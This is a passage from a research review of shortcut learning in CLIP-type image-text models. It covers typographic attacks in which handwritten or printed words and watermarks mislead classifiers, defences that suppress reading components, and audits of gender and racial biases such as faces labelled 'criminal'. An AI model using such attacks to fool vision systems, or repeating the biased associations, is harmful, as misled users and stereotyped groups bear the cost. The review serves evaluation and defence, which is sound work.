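The filter removes nearly all the pairs in which only the text in the image matches the caption. It also removes half of the pairs in which both the text and the visual content match, which it was meant to keep. But a rule that removes any image sharing text with its caption discards more than three quarters of those pairs.

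Starting from 64 million LAION pairs and with the same amount of training, a ViT-B/32 reached 20.4% ImageNet accuracy without further filtering and 25.8% with T-MARS. Removing images that share text with their captions gave 23.1%, and keeping the half with the highest ordinary CLIP similarity gave 20.1%. On DataComp's pool of 128 million pairs, T-MARS reached 33.0%, compared with 27.3% for filtering by CLIP similarity. The paper's headline gain of 6.5 points comes from combining T-MARS with another filter.

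In a smaller experiment, Maini and colleagues added different kinds of image-caption pairs to 180,000 captioned ImageNet photographs and retrained the model. Pairs in which only the text in the image matched the caption lowered accuracy about as much as pairs with a wrong caption. Pairs in which the picture matched the caption raised accuracy by similar amounts whether or not the image also contained text.

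All these tests measure how well a model recognises objects in ordinary photographs. Maini and colleagues didn't test their models on images containing misleading words. T-MARS may well weaken the shortcut, since it removes image-caption pairs that a model can match just by reading the text, but higher accuracy on ImageNet isn't evidence that it does.

### Photographs with handwritten notes

SCAM (Subtle Character Attacks on Multimodal Models) does measure this shortcut. Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025) took 1,162 photographs of objects, each next to a sticky note with an unrelated handwritten English word, such as a clock next to the word "taxi". The photographs include 660 objects and 206 words. For each one, they made a clean copy by covering the word with the colour of the note, and a synthetic copy by printing the word back onto the covered note.

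The model has to choose between the object's name and the written word. Each option's vector is an average over many prompt templates. Guessing would get 50%, so a score below that means the model usually picks the written word. The 99 CLIP-type models lost 26 percentage points of accuracy on average when the handwritten word was visible.

| Image encoder | Training data | Writing covered | Handwritten word |
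|---|---|---|---|
| RN50x4 | OpenAI's corpus | 98.2% | 32.9% |
| ViT-B/16 | OpenAI's corpus | 97.6% | 39.7% |
| ViT-B/16 | LAION-2B | 98.7% | 69.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | DataComp-1B | 99.1% | 68.4% |
| ViT-B/16 (SigLIP) | WebLI | 99.2% | 81.4% |
| ViT-B/16 | CommonPool, 1.28 billion pairs, unfiltered | 98.0% | 88.7% |
| ViT-B/16 | The same pool, filtered by CLIP similarity | 98.5% | 71.2% |
| ViT-L/14 | CommonPool, 12.8 billion pairs, unfiltered | 99.5% | 74.7% |
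| ViT-L/14 | The same pool, filtered by CLIP similarity | 99.5% | 57.6% |
| ViT-B/32 | CommonPool, 13 million pairs, unfiltered | 74.7% | 74.3% |

RN50x4, the model used in the apple and meerkat examples, gets only a third of the photographs right, so its mistake on the apple was typical.

The two CommonPool comparisons are the best evidence that filtering strengthens the shortcut. Each keeps the pool, the network and the length of training the same, and in both, filtering by OpenAI's CLIP lowers accuracy under attack by 17 or 18 points. That fits Lin and colleagues' finding that the filter tends to keep images with repeated words. Repeated words may not be the only cause, because the filtered corpora also have better captions in general, which could help a model learn to read as well as to recognise objects.

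As on CounterAnimal, a small drop in accuracy can mean that the model is weak. The model trained on 13 million pairs loses almost no accuracy, but it misclassifies a quarter of the clean photographs and probably hasn't learned to read well enough for a note to mislead it.

The OpenAI and LAION-2B results seem to contradict Lin and colleagues, who concluded that the LAION-2B model is more biased towards text. Their test has no object in it, and it compares raw similarities between two models, one of which may produce higher similarities for every matching pair. SCAM compares the word and the object within one model, which comes closer to testing which of them decides the answer. On that test, OpenAI's models are clearly worse. Nobody outside OpenAI can check whether its training captions repeat printed words more often.

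The models also rank differently on text than on backgrounds. OpenAI's ViT-B/16 lost less accuracy than the LAION-2B version on CounterAnimal, but it lost more on SCAM, 58 points against 30. A good result on backgrounds therefore doesn't show that a model handles text well.

### Synthetic text, patches and model size

Researchers often test this shortcut by adding printed words to existing photographs, which is much easier than writing notes by hand. For CLIP-type models, printed words lower accuracy by 36 points on average and handwritten ones by 26, although Westerhoff and colleagues conclude that synthetic attacks are as effective as real ones. Among models with over 90% accuracy on the clean photographs, the two versions gave the same outcome on about 85% of the images. Where they differed, usually only the printed word fooled the model. Printed words are therefore a fair way to compare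 models, but they exaggerate the danger from handwriting.

Larger notes do more harm, and smaller image patches usually do too. The full results include both a ViT-B/32 and a ViT-B/16 for six training corpora. The ViT-B/16, which has smaller patches, does worse under attack for every corpus except LAION-400M, and about 12 points worse on average across all six. The ViT-B/32 probably does better because its 32-by-32-pixel patches blur several strokes of handwriting together. On CounterAnimal, UrbanCars and COVAR, smaller patches helped because they let the model see more of the object. Smaller patches can therefore weaken a background shortcut and strengthen a text shortcut.

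Model size has no clear effect on accuracy under attack. Among the models trained on LAION-2B, accuracy is 74.7% for the small ViT-B/32, 62.5% for ViT-L/14, 63.0% for ViT-H/14 and 70.9% for the much larger ViT-bigG/14.

*From What to How*, the audit of CLIP's internal components, seems to conflict with SCAM on model size. It reports that larger models handle its 21 cases of misleading text better. The audit measures how often a true photograph of a class scores higher similarity to the class name than a misleading photograph of something else. A larger model can improve on this by scoring the true photographs higher, even if misleading text raises the other photographs' scores as much as before. SCAM instead puts the object and the word in the same picture. The audit also takes its cases from the errors of a ViT-B/16, which favours the other models.

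### Watermarks

A watermark can mislead a model in two ways. A model that can read may match a word in the watermark to a prompt. Even without reading the watermark, a model may learn to associate its pattern of faint characters with a label, as it learns to associate snow with polar bears.

In ImageNet, Chinese watermarks are correlated with certain classes, and a network can learn this correlation without reading the text. Researchers already knew that the watermarks affect the class "carton". *Mark My Words* (2023) found many more affected classes, and every ImageNet-trained network in the study was sensitive to the watermarks. Leaving out the most sensitive internal features when retraining for a new task reduced this sensitivity with little loss of accuracy. ImageNet networks are trained on numbered classes without their names, so they have no reason to learn what the characters mean.

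*A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, by Li and colleagues, introduced ImageNet-W, which adds watermarks to ImageNet photographs to measure how much a model relies on text in the image. *SwordBench* adapts ImageNet-W to ten classes, such as "tractor", "goldfish" and "church", and prints a class name as transparent text across the picture. It first trains classifiers on the vectors of CLIP, SigLIP and DINOv2, using photographs with the correct class name printed on them. It then keeps only the pairs of object and wrong class name that cause a large drop in accuracy.

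As with Waterbirds, the classifier learns the shortcut from the training photographs, so a drop in accuracy doesn't show that CLIP learned it from the web. The test can therefore also be run on DINOv2, which was trained without captions. To measure a web-learned shortcut, researchers would have to skip training the classifier and compare CLIP's zero-shot answers for the same photograph with and without the watermark, as SCAM does with notes.

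The audit found some evidence that CLIP represents watermarks. Some components in a ViT-L/14 respond to watermarks, to captions inside images, and to the letter O or the digit 0, but they don't necessarily change the model's answers.

### Turning the reading off

Several defences change CLIP's image encoder without retraining it, using findings about attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between patches. *Not What You Asked For* (2026), a paper on robots that pick up household objects, summarises earlier work that traced CLIP's sensitivity to text back to particular heads in the later layers. These heads copy information from the patches with text into the summary token.

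Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, find such heads without labelled data and suppress them when the model runs. Across five CLIP models and four sets of images with misleading text, they report improvements of up to 46.9%, while accuracy on general images falls by at most 1%. Some models have a lot of room to improve, as OpenAI's results on SCAM show.

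Better prompts also help. In the audit, using a prompt template and a longer class description together raised the chance of ranking the true photograph above the misleading one by about 12 percentage points, with a standard error of about three. Each change alone raised it by six or seven points, which is within about two standard errors of zero. But better prompts don't eliminate the problem, because SCAM's drops occur even with averaged templates.

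Chat models that use a CLIP encoder to process images can inherit the problem, but a better encoder doesn't always solve it. *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (2026) reports that changing the responsible components in the encoder made several chat models more accurate on questions about images with misleading text. Westerhoff and colleagues trained a LLaVA model with a different encoder that had resisted the notes much better on its own, but the new model scored 45.5% on SCAM, compared with 54.7% for the original. It also did worse on the clean photographs. They tried only one small language model and didn't tune the training, so poor training may explain the lower scores.

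### When is reading a shortcut?

Text is often the right evidence. A sign may be all that distinguishes a bakery from a café, and only the label shows what is in an opaque tin. Lin and colleagues themselves mention slogans and brand logos as concepts that people express through text.

They also trained two versions of BLIP, a model that can answer questions about images, on three million image-caption pairs each. One version saw only images that contained text, and the other saw only images without it. The version trained with text scored 19.1% on questions that require reading, against 13.7% for the other, but it did worse on ordinary questions about photographs, with 68.9% against 71.2%.

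Whether reading the text in an image is a shortcut depends on the question. *QuISE* (2026), a defence for models that answer questions about images, therefore edits only text that is irrelevant to the question. By the same reasoning, CLIP is using text as a shortcut if changing only the words in a picture changes CLIP's answer without changing the answer that the whole picture best supports.

| Picture | Question | Does changing the words change the best answer? | Reading is |
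|---|---|---|---|
| Apple with a note saying "iPod" | What is the object? | No | A shortcut |
| Apple with a note saying "iPod" | What does the note say? | Yes | Necessary |
| Shop front with a sign saying "bakery" | What kind of shop is it? | Usually | Evidence |
| Opaque tin labelled "tomatoes" | What is in the tin? | Yes | Evidence |
| Dog with a photo agency's watermark | What is the animal? | No | A shortcut |

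SCAM meets this criterion well, because the object is visible in both copies of each photograph and only the writing changes. Its average drop of 26 points is therefore a reasonable estimate of how much the shortcut lowers accuracy on such pictures. A drop in accuracy after covering the word "bakery" on a shop front would not be evidence of a shortcut.

CLIP's training doesn't distinguish between an object and its written name. A caption such as "taxi" may refer to a car in the picture or to a word on a note, and the loss rewards a match in either case. The prompt "a photo of a taxi" is meant to identify the object, but its similarity score reflects both kinds of match. Part of the error on the clock image therefore comes from using a general measure of how well words fit an image to decide which object it shows.

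The criterion also affects how to judge the defences. A method that made CLIP unable to read would do very well on SCAM and might lose no accuracy on ordinary photographs of animals and furniture, but it would fail on the bakery. A fair test would include both pictures with misleading notes and pictures whose text is the best evidence of what they show, such as shop fronts and packaging.

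## Do CelebA's correlations match the social shortcuts CLIP learned from the web?

CelebA covers one social cue, gender, and one harmless label, hair colour, so at best it matches a small part of what CLIP learned about people. Researchers who examined LAION found captions that link men and Middle Eastern people with crime, and women with nursing and housekeeping. CelebA's hair-colour test can't detect any of these links. Even for hair colour, no one seems to have published how often web captions use "blond" for women and for men.

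### Which group does zero-shot CLIP get wrong?

*ExMap* (2024), a paper on making trained classifiers more robust, gives the usual argument for a gender shortcut: CelebA's training split has so few blond men that a network should learn gender as a cue for hair colour. That argument doesn't apply to zero-shot CLIP, which isn't fine-tuned on that split. Wu and Cai nonetheless write that CLIP often relies on gendered facial features, such as the eyes or nose, to predict hair colour. Sarridis and colleagues also name blond men as the typical worst group, but don't give each group's accuracy.

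If CLIP did link "blond" with women, the link would hurt accuracy on two groups by pulling blond men towards "not blond" and women who aren't blond towards "blond". Which group does worse depends on the offset. For example, the margin model from the Waterbirds analysis could have an object effect of 1.5, a gender effect of 0.3 and an offset of 0.4 towards "blond". Blond men would then have a margin of 1.6 and an accuracy of about 95%, while women who aren't blond would have a margin of 0.8 and an accuracy of about 79%. Reversing the offset would swap the two groups' results.

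Ye and colleagues' scores for ViT-L/14 imply an offset towards "blond", which would make non-blond women the worse group. Papers report nine different worst-group accuracies for unmodified CLIP with fixed prompts, and six of them don't match any whole number of correct classifications among the 180 blond men in the official test split. Unless those papers used another split, blond men weren't the worst group in those six cases either.

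The closest thing to a direct check is a test of Qwen2-VL, a chat model that accepts images and, like CLIP, learned from web data. *SpurLens* (2025) reports how accurately it judged whether the person in each CelebA picture has blond hair. It was right for 96.6% of blond men, the group on which classifiers trained on CelebA do worst, and 98.3% of blond women. It did worst on women who aren't blond, at 74.8%.

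The 74.8% may reflect ambiguous hair colour rather than gender. In many of the pictures where Qwen2-VL disagreed with the label, the colour was unclear even to people. If more women than men in CelebA have light brown or highlighted hair, the group will be harder for any model to classify.

### Does "blond" go with women in web captions?

In CelebA's training split, women make up 94% of the blond people and 58% of everyone. The equivalent figure for the web would be the share of women among the people in images whose captions contain "blond" or "blonde". The two main word lists that researchers have used to audit gender in LAION don't seem to include either word. One has 25 words for appearance, including "attractive" and "young", but none for hair colour. The other consists largely of social roles and occupations, such as "homeowner" and "sailor".

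The web figure could easily be as lopsided as CelebA's, for reasons unrelated to how many men are blond. Captions leave out most hair colours, so the figure depends on when people choose to mention them. Many English writers also use "blonde" for women and "blond" for men, and "a blonde" as a noun nearly always means a woman. The spelling in the prompt may therefore affect the score. Wu and Cai use "blond hair", while Sarridis and colleagues use "blonde" and "platinum blonde".

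*Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a gender classifier built on CLIP's vectors and applied to CelebA faces. The classifier's predictions varied with the strength of an internal CLIP feature for "blondes", as they did with features for beards and glasses. This is some evidence that CLIP connects blond hair with gender, but if the classifier was trained on CelebA's labels, it could have learned the link from them instead of from CLIP.

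### Who appears in LAION-400M

The most complete audit of people in a web corpus is by Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*. They worked with the 376 million pairs whose images they could still download in 2022, and labelled the people in them in four steps:

1. An object detector drew a box around each person, 277 million in all. The researchers dropped boxes with a side shorter than 30 pixels, because automatic gender labels no longer agreed reliably with human ones at that size. This left 200 million boxes in 108 million images.
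2. Three chat models that accept images labelled 3 million of the boxes as female, male, mixed or unclear. The researchers kept 100,000 boxes, nearly all of which had the same label from all three models.
3. They fine-tuned a SigLIP model on most of these and used it to label every box. It agreed with the chat models' consensus on 97.2% of the boxes held back for testing.
4. They trained a second classifier in a similar way for seven categories of race or ethnicity, starting from images whose captions mention related countries or terms. Its agreement was 87.4%.

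Two people then labelled 648 of the images by hand. They and the classifier never confused men with women. For race, the classifier agreed with the annotators about as well as they agreed with each other (Cohen's kappa of 0.64 and 0.65, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). The racial categories are evidently hard to judge from a photograph.

Men appear in about 42% of the boxes and women in 35%, and the rest are mixed or unclear. Girrbach and colleagues then found every image whose caption contained one of 63 crime-related words and compared the people in those images with the people in the whole corpus.

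| Group | Change in the group's share when the caption has a crime word |
|---|---|
| Men | +57% |
| Middle Eastern | +206% |
| Black | +51% |
| Southeast Asian | +20% |
| Latino | +19% |
| South Asian | +13% |
| White | −22% |
| East Asian | −22% |

Middle Eastern people are therefore about three times as common in these images as in the corpus overall. A picture with a crime word in its caption may show a victim, a police officer or an actor rather than someone accused of a crime, but CLIP's loss doesn't distinguish between them.

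Captions were also more often negative in tone for images of men than for images of women (33% against 21%, excluding neutral captions). For images of Middle Eastern people, the figure was 40%.

### How much of CLIP's gender bias the counts explain

Girrbach and colleagues next tested whether these counts predict what CLIP learned. For each word $c$, they took the images that show only men or only women and have $c$ in the caption, and calculated the share that show women. This share pairs what the image shows with what the caption says, as the linear model of CLIP's training requires.

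They then measured the bias of the model. With $F$ for a set of pictures of women and $M$ for a set of pictures of men, the score is

$$d(c)=\frac{\text{mean}_{x\in F}\cos(x,c)-\text{mean}_{y\in M}\cos(y,c)}{\text{std}_{w\in F\cup M}\cos(w,c)}$$

A positive $d$ means the word's vector is closer to pictures of women. A score of 1 means the two averages differ by one standard deviation.

Across 2,261 words for social categories, the share of women in the data had a correlation of 0.84 with the scores of a ViT-B/32 trained on LAION-400M when the test pictures came from LAION. A linear fit explains 71% of the variation in scores on those pictures, and 57% and 64% on pictures from two other collections. The pattern held across 12 CLIP models. Curved fits explained only one to three percentage points more, which is good support for the idea that simple co-occurrence drives much of the learned association.

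The abstract describes this as predicting "60-70% of gender bias", but the figure measures only how well the counts rank words from male-leaning to female-leaning. The fit would be just as good if CLIP placed every word closer to men than the data warrant.

The fit may also look better than it should for two reasons. First, the gender classifier is a fine-tuned SigLIP model, and Girrbach and colleagues found that it sometimes inferred gender from clothing when most of the person was hidden. If it labels a half-hidden person in a nurse's uniform as a woman, CLIP-like associations enter the data counts. Second, some words, such as "actress" and "policeman" on the shorter list, have a gender by definition, so their link to gender isn't a stereotype.

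The same analysis was inconclusive for race because too few of the words appeared often enough with people who aren't white. The strongest association in the data, between Middle Eastern people and crime words, therefore hasn't been statistically linked to model scores the way gender associations have.

### The label "criminal"

*The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling* (Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues, 2024) tested 14 CLIP models on 597 portraits from the Chicago Face Dataset, in which everyone has a neutral expression and wears the same grey T-shirt. For each portrait, the model chose among eight labels: "human being", "animal", "gorilla", "chimpanzee", "orangutan", "thief", "criminal" and "suspicious person". All but the first came from an experiment in OpenAI's CLIP paper. The table gives the percentage of men the models labelled "criminal".

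| Network | Training data | Black | Latino | White | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | LAION-400M | 99.5 | 98.1 | 89.2 | 88.9 |
| ViT-B/32 | LAION-2B | 79.6 | 51.0 | 33.3 | 9.6 |
| ViT-B/16 | LAION-400M | 89.0 | 84.1 | 62.6 | 41.8 |
| ViT-B/16 | LAION-2B | 49.5 | 38.5 | 26.9 | 9.6 |
| ViT-L/14 | LAION-400M | 12.4 | 1.9 | 8.1 | 0.0 |
| ViT-L/14 | LAION-2B | 77.4 | 71.2 | 61.3 | 28.8 |

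When trained on the larger dataset, ViT-L/14 labels far more men "criminal", while the two smaller networks label far fewer. The ViT-L/14 rate rises by 65 percentage points for Black men and 69 for Latino men. (The abstract gives these as "65%" and "69%", which could suggest much smaller changes.) The networks label women "criminal" less often than men of the same group, except that ViT-L/14 trained on LAION-400M does so more often for Black and Latina women.

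Much of each change is common to all groups. When ViT-L/14 is trained on LAION-2B instead, the rate for white men also rises by 53 points. The portraits look somewhat like police mugshots, and web captions seldom describe a photograph as "a human being", so a model could easily favour "criminal" for everyone. Here too, an offset can change the scores a lot.

The offset doesn't explain the differences between groups, because everyone gets the same eight labels. In all six rows, the rate is higher for Black men than for white men. The gap grows from 4 to 16 points for ViT-L/14, stays about the same for ViT-B/16 (26 and 23 points), and grows from 10 to 46 points for ViT-B/32. Part of this last increase occurs because the ViT-B/32 trained on LAION-400M labelled nearly all the men "criminal", which left little room for a gap. The racial difference is therefore a more consistent finding than any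 effect of dataset size.

An earlier audit of the same faces, *On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps* (2023), reported that the average probability of "criminal" for Black men rose from 0.22 to 0.65 between the two datasets, while ImageNet accuracy rose by only 1.5%. The later audit's ViT-B results show that this rise doesn't always occur. The models also differ in ways other than their data, such as batch size and length of training.

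Birhane and colleagues warn that different labels, prompts or networks could reverse their results. They aimed to show that someone following the standard example code can easily end up with a biased classifier. In preliminary checks, they found that the "criminal" label correlated strongly with measurements such as a face's width-to-height ratio. CLIP may therefore be using a feature that varies both between and within groups.

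### Which words CLIP attaches to which faces

Hamidieh, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Implicit Social Biases in Vision-Language Models*, used a much longer word list, So-B-IT, which has 374 words in ten categories, including occupation, behaviour, religion and criminal justice. They put each word into a prompt such as "a photo of a/an [adjective] person" and compared the prompt with face photographs from FairFace, a collection roughly balanced by gender and across seven racial groups. They calculated a score like $d$ for each group and looked at the 100 faces most similar to each prompt.

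In a ViT-H/14 trained on LAION-2B, "terrorist" was the crime word closest to Middle Eastern faces, with a score of 1.05. The top behaviour word was "ambitious" for men and "bossy" for women. More than half of the 100 faces closest to "homemaker" were Indian women, compared with about 7 expected from an unbiased model.

But the top 100 faces exaggerate small differences. Suppose men's faces score half a standard deviation higher than women's for some word, and the scores are normally distributed. A randomly chosen man then outranks a randomly chosen woman 64% of the time, but about 85 of the top 100 faces out of 100,000 will be men. The share of men in the top 100 is the relevant figure for an image search engine, because users see only the top results, but the scores are a better guide for a classifier.

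Hamidieh and colleagues also looked in LAION-400M for the source of the gender stereotypes. Among captions that contain an occupation and a gendered pronoun, 69% of those with "nurse" had a female pronoun and 74% of those with "CEO" had a male one. These captions are a small, unusual sample, since most alt-text has no pronouns, but the associations run in the same direction as those in the image counts of Girrbach and colleagues.

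Another group's method had already reduced gender bias in one of the four models tested. That model had the least gender bias of the four and the most racial bias. UrbanCars was built to detect this kind of trade-off between shortcuts, but CelebA's hair-colour task would miss it because its groups don't include race. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of debiasing, though, because the debiased model was a ViT-B/16 and OpenAI's original was a ViT-B/32.

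### Group accuracy and association scores

Worst-group accuracy requires a correct label for every picture. No face has "ambitious" or "terrorist" as its correct label, so an association test instead measures whether a word lies closer to one group of people than to another. A constant preference for one word also affects the two measures differently.

| Measure | Needs a correct answer | A constant preference for one word changes the result |
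|---|---|---|
| Worst-group accuracy (CelebA) | Yes | Yes |
| Share of faces with a given label ("criminal") | No | Yes |
| Association score $d$ | No | No |
| Make-up of the 100 closest faces | No | No |

In the margin model, subtracting the margin for blond men from the margin for blond women gives $(a+b+c)-(a-b+c)=2b$, so the offset cancels and only the gender effect remains. An association score isolates the effect in the same way, but unlike worst-group accuracy, it doesn't show whether the effect is large enough to change an answer.

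No study seems to report both worst-group accuracy and association scores for the same CLIP models. In the closest study, *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance*, Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues (2025) ran 26 association tests on 131 CLIP models. The tests measure whether a model places groups such as young and old people closer to pleasant or unpleasant words and pictures. The training dataset predicted the results better than the network's design or size did. Models trained on data chosen by a filtering network tended to show more bias.

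Ghate and colleagues compared these scores with average accuracy on 35 image tasks, but average accuracy doesn't show how well a model does on its worst group. The strongest correlation, 0.78, was for a test of whether a model associates pleasantness more with musical instruments than with weapons. A model that represents images well should make that association, so the correlation isn't evidence that accuracy brings prejudice. On gender, more accurate models had more positive associations with men, although the human stereotype in these tests favours women.

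Sarridis and colleagues report CelebA results for some of the models in the audits of faces, which allows a rough comparison. Five of the six kinds of model in the "criminal" table have a CelebA score. Their worst-group accuracies range from 77.4% to 83.3%, while the share of Black men they label "criminal" ranges from 49.5% to 99.5%. The ViT-B/32 trained on LAION-400M has the highest "criminal" rate and the second-best CelebA score. The ViT-H/14 trained on LAION-2B had the most gender bias of the models Hamidieh and colleagues tested, including OpenAI's ViT-B/32, but it scores higher than that model on CelebA (84.4% against 75.8%).

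The comparison covers few models, and the CelebA figures come from different prompts and pictures. Still, the results give no reason to expect that a model with a good CelebA score will have weak social associations, even for gender.

### The case for CelebA, and its labels

Sarridis and colleagues defend their choice of benchmarks by arguing that reliable worst-group evaluation requires known groups. CelebA also has a visible correct answer, so an accuracy gap between men and women with the same hair colour means that the model is making mistakes about real people. A score of 0.5 for "ambitious" can't be interpreted as directly. Researchers also don't have to attach an insulting word to anyone's photograph to run the test. CelebA is a reasonable check on whether gender changes an answer that it shouldn't affect, provided that the results include all four groups.

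CelebA is a less controlled check than Waterbirds because researchers can't paste gender into an image. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) describes gender as arguably the most complex of the misleading cues it covers, since a model has to infer it from many simpler facial features. Hair colour is also correlated with other cues. *Decompose-and-Compose* (2024) gives counts showing that 46% of the blond people in CelebA have wavy hair, compared with 29% of the others, and notes that short hair seems to be rarer among blond people. A model that links "blond" with long, wavy hair would make many of the same mistakes as one that uses gender.

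The labels are also unreliable. Human checkers in *MAAD-Face* (2020) judged about 85% of CelebA's attribute labels correct. *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values* (2022) compares the original labels with new annotations and finds that 4.2% of 500 faces labelled male were mislabelled, compared with 0.2% of those not labelled male. It also finds that 17% of the positive labels for grey hair were wrong.

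An error rate of 4.2% would greatly affect the smallest group. The test split has 7,715 people labelled as men, so about 324 would be women. If 20% of these women are blond, like the other women in the test split, about 65 of the 180 "blond men" are women. A model with a gender shortcut would easily classify these women correctly, which would inflate its accuracy on "blond men". The estimate is rough because it rests on 21 errors, but someone could check the 180 photographs in an afternoon.

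Bell and colleagues' objection to CelebA's yes-or-no gender label also applies to part of the web audits. Girrbach and colleagues record only perceived gender, as male or female wherever they can tell, and call this a key limitation. The people in the Chicago Face Dataset classified themselves but had to choose from two genders and four racial groups.
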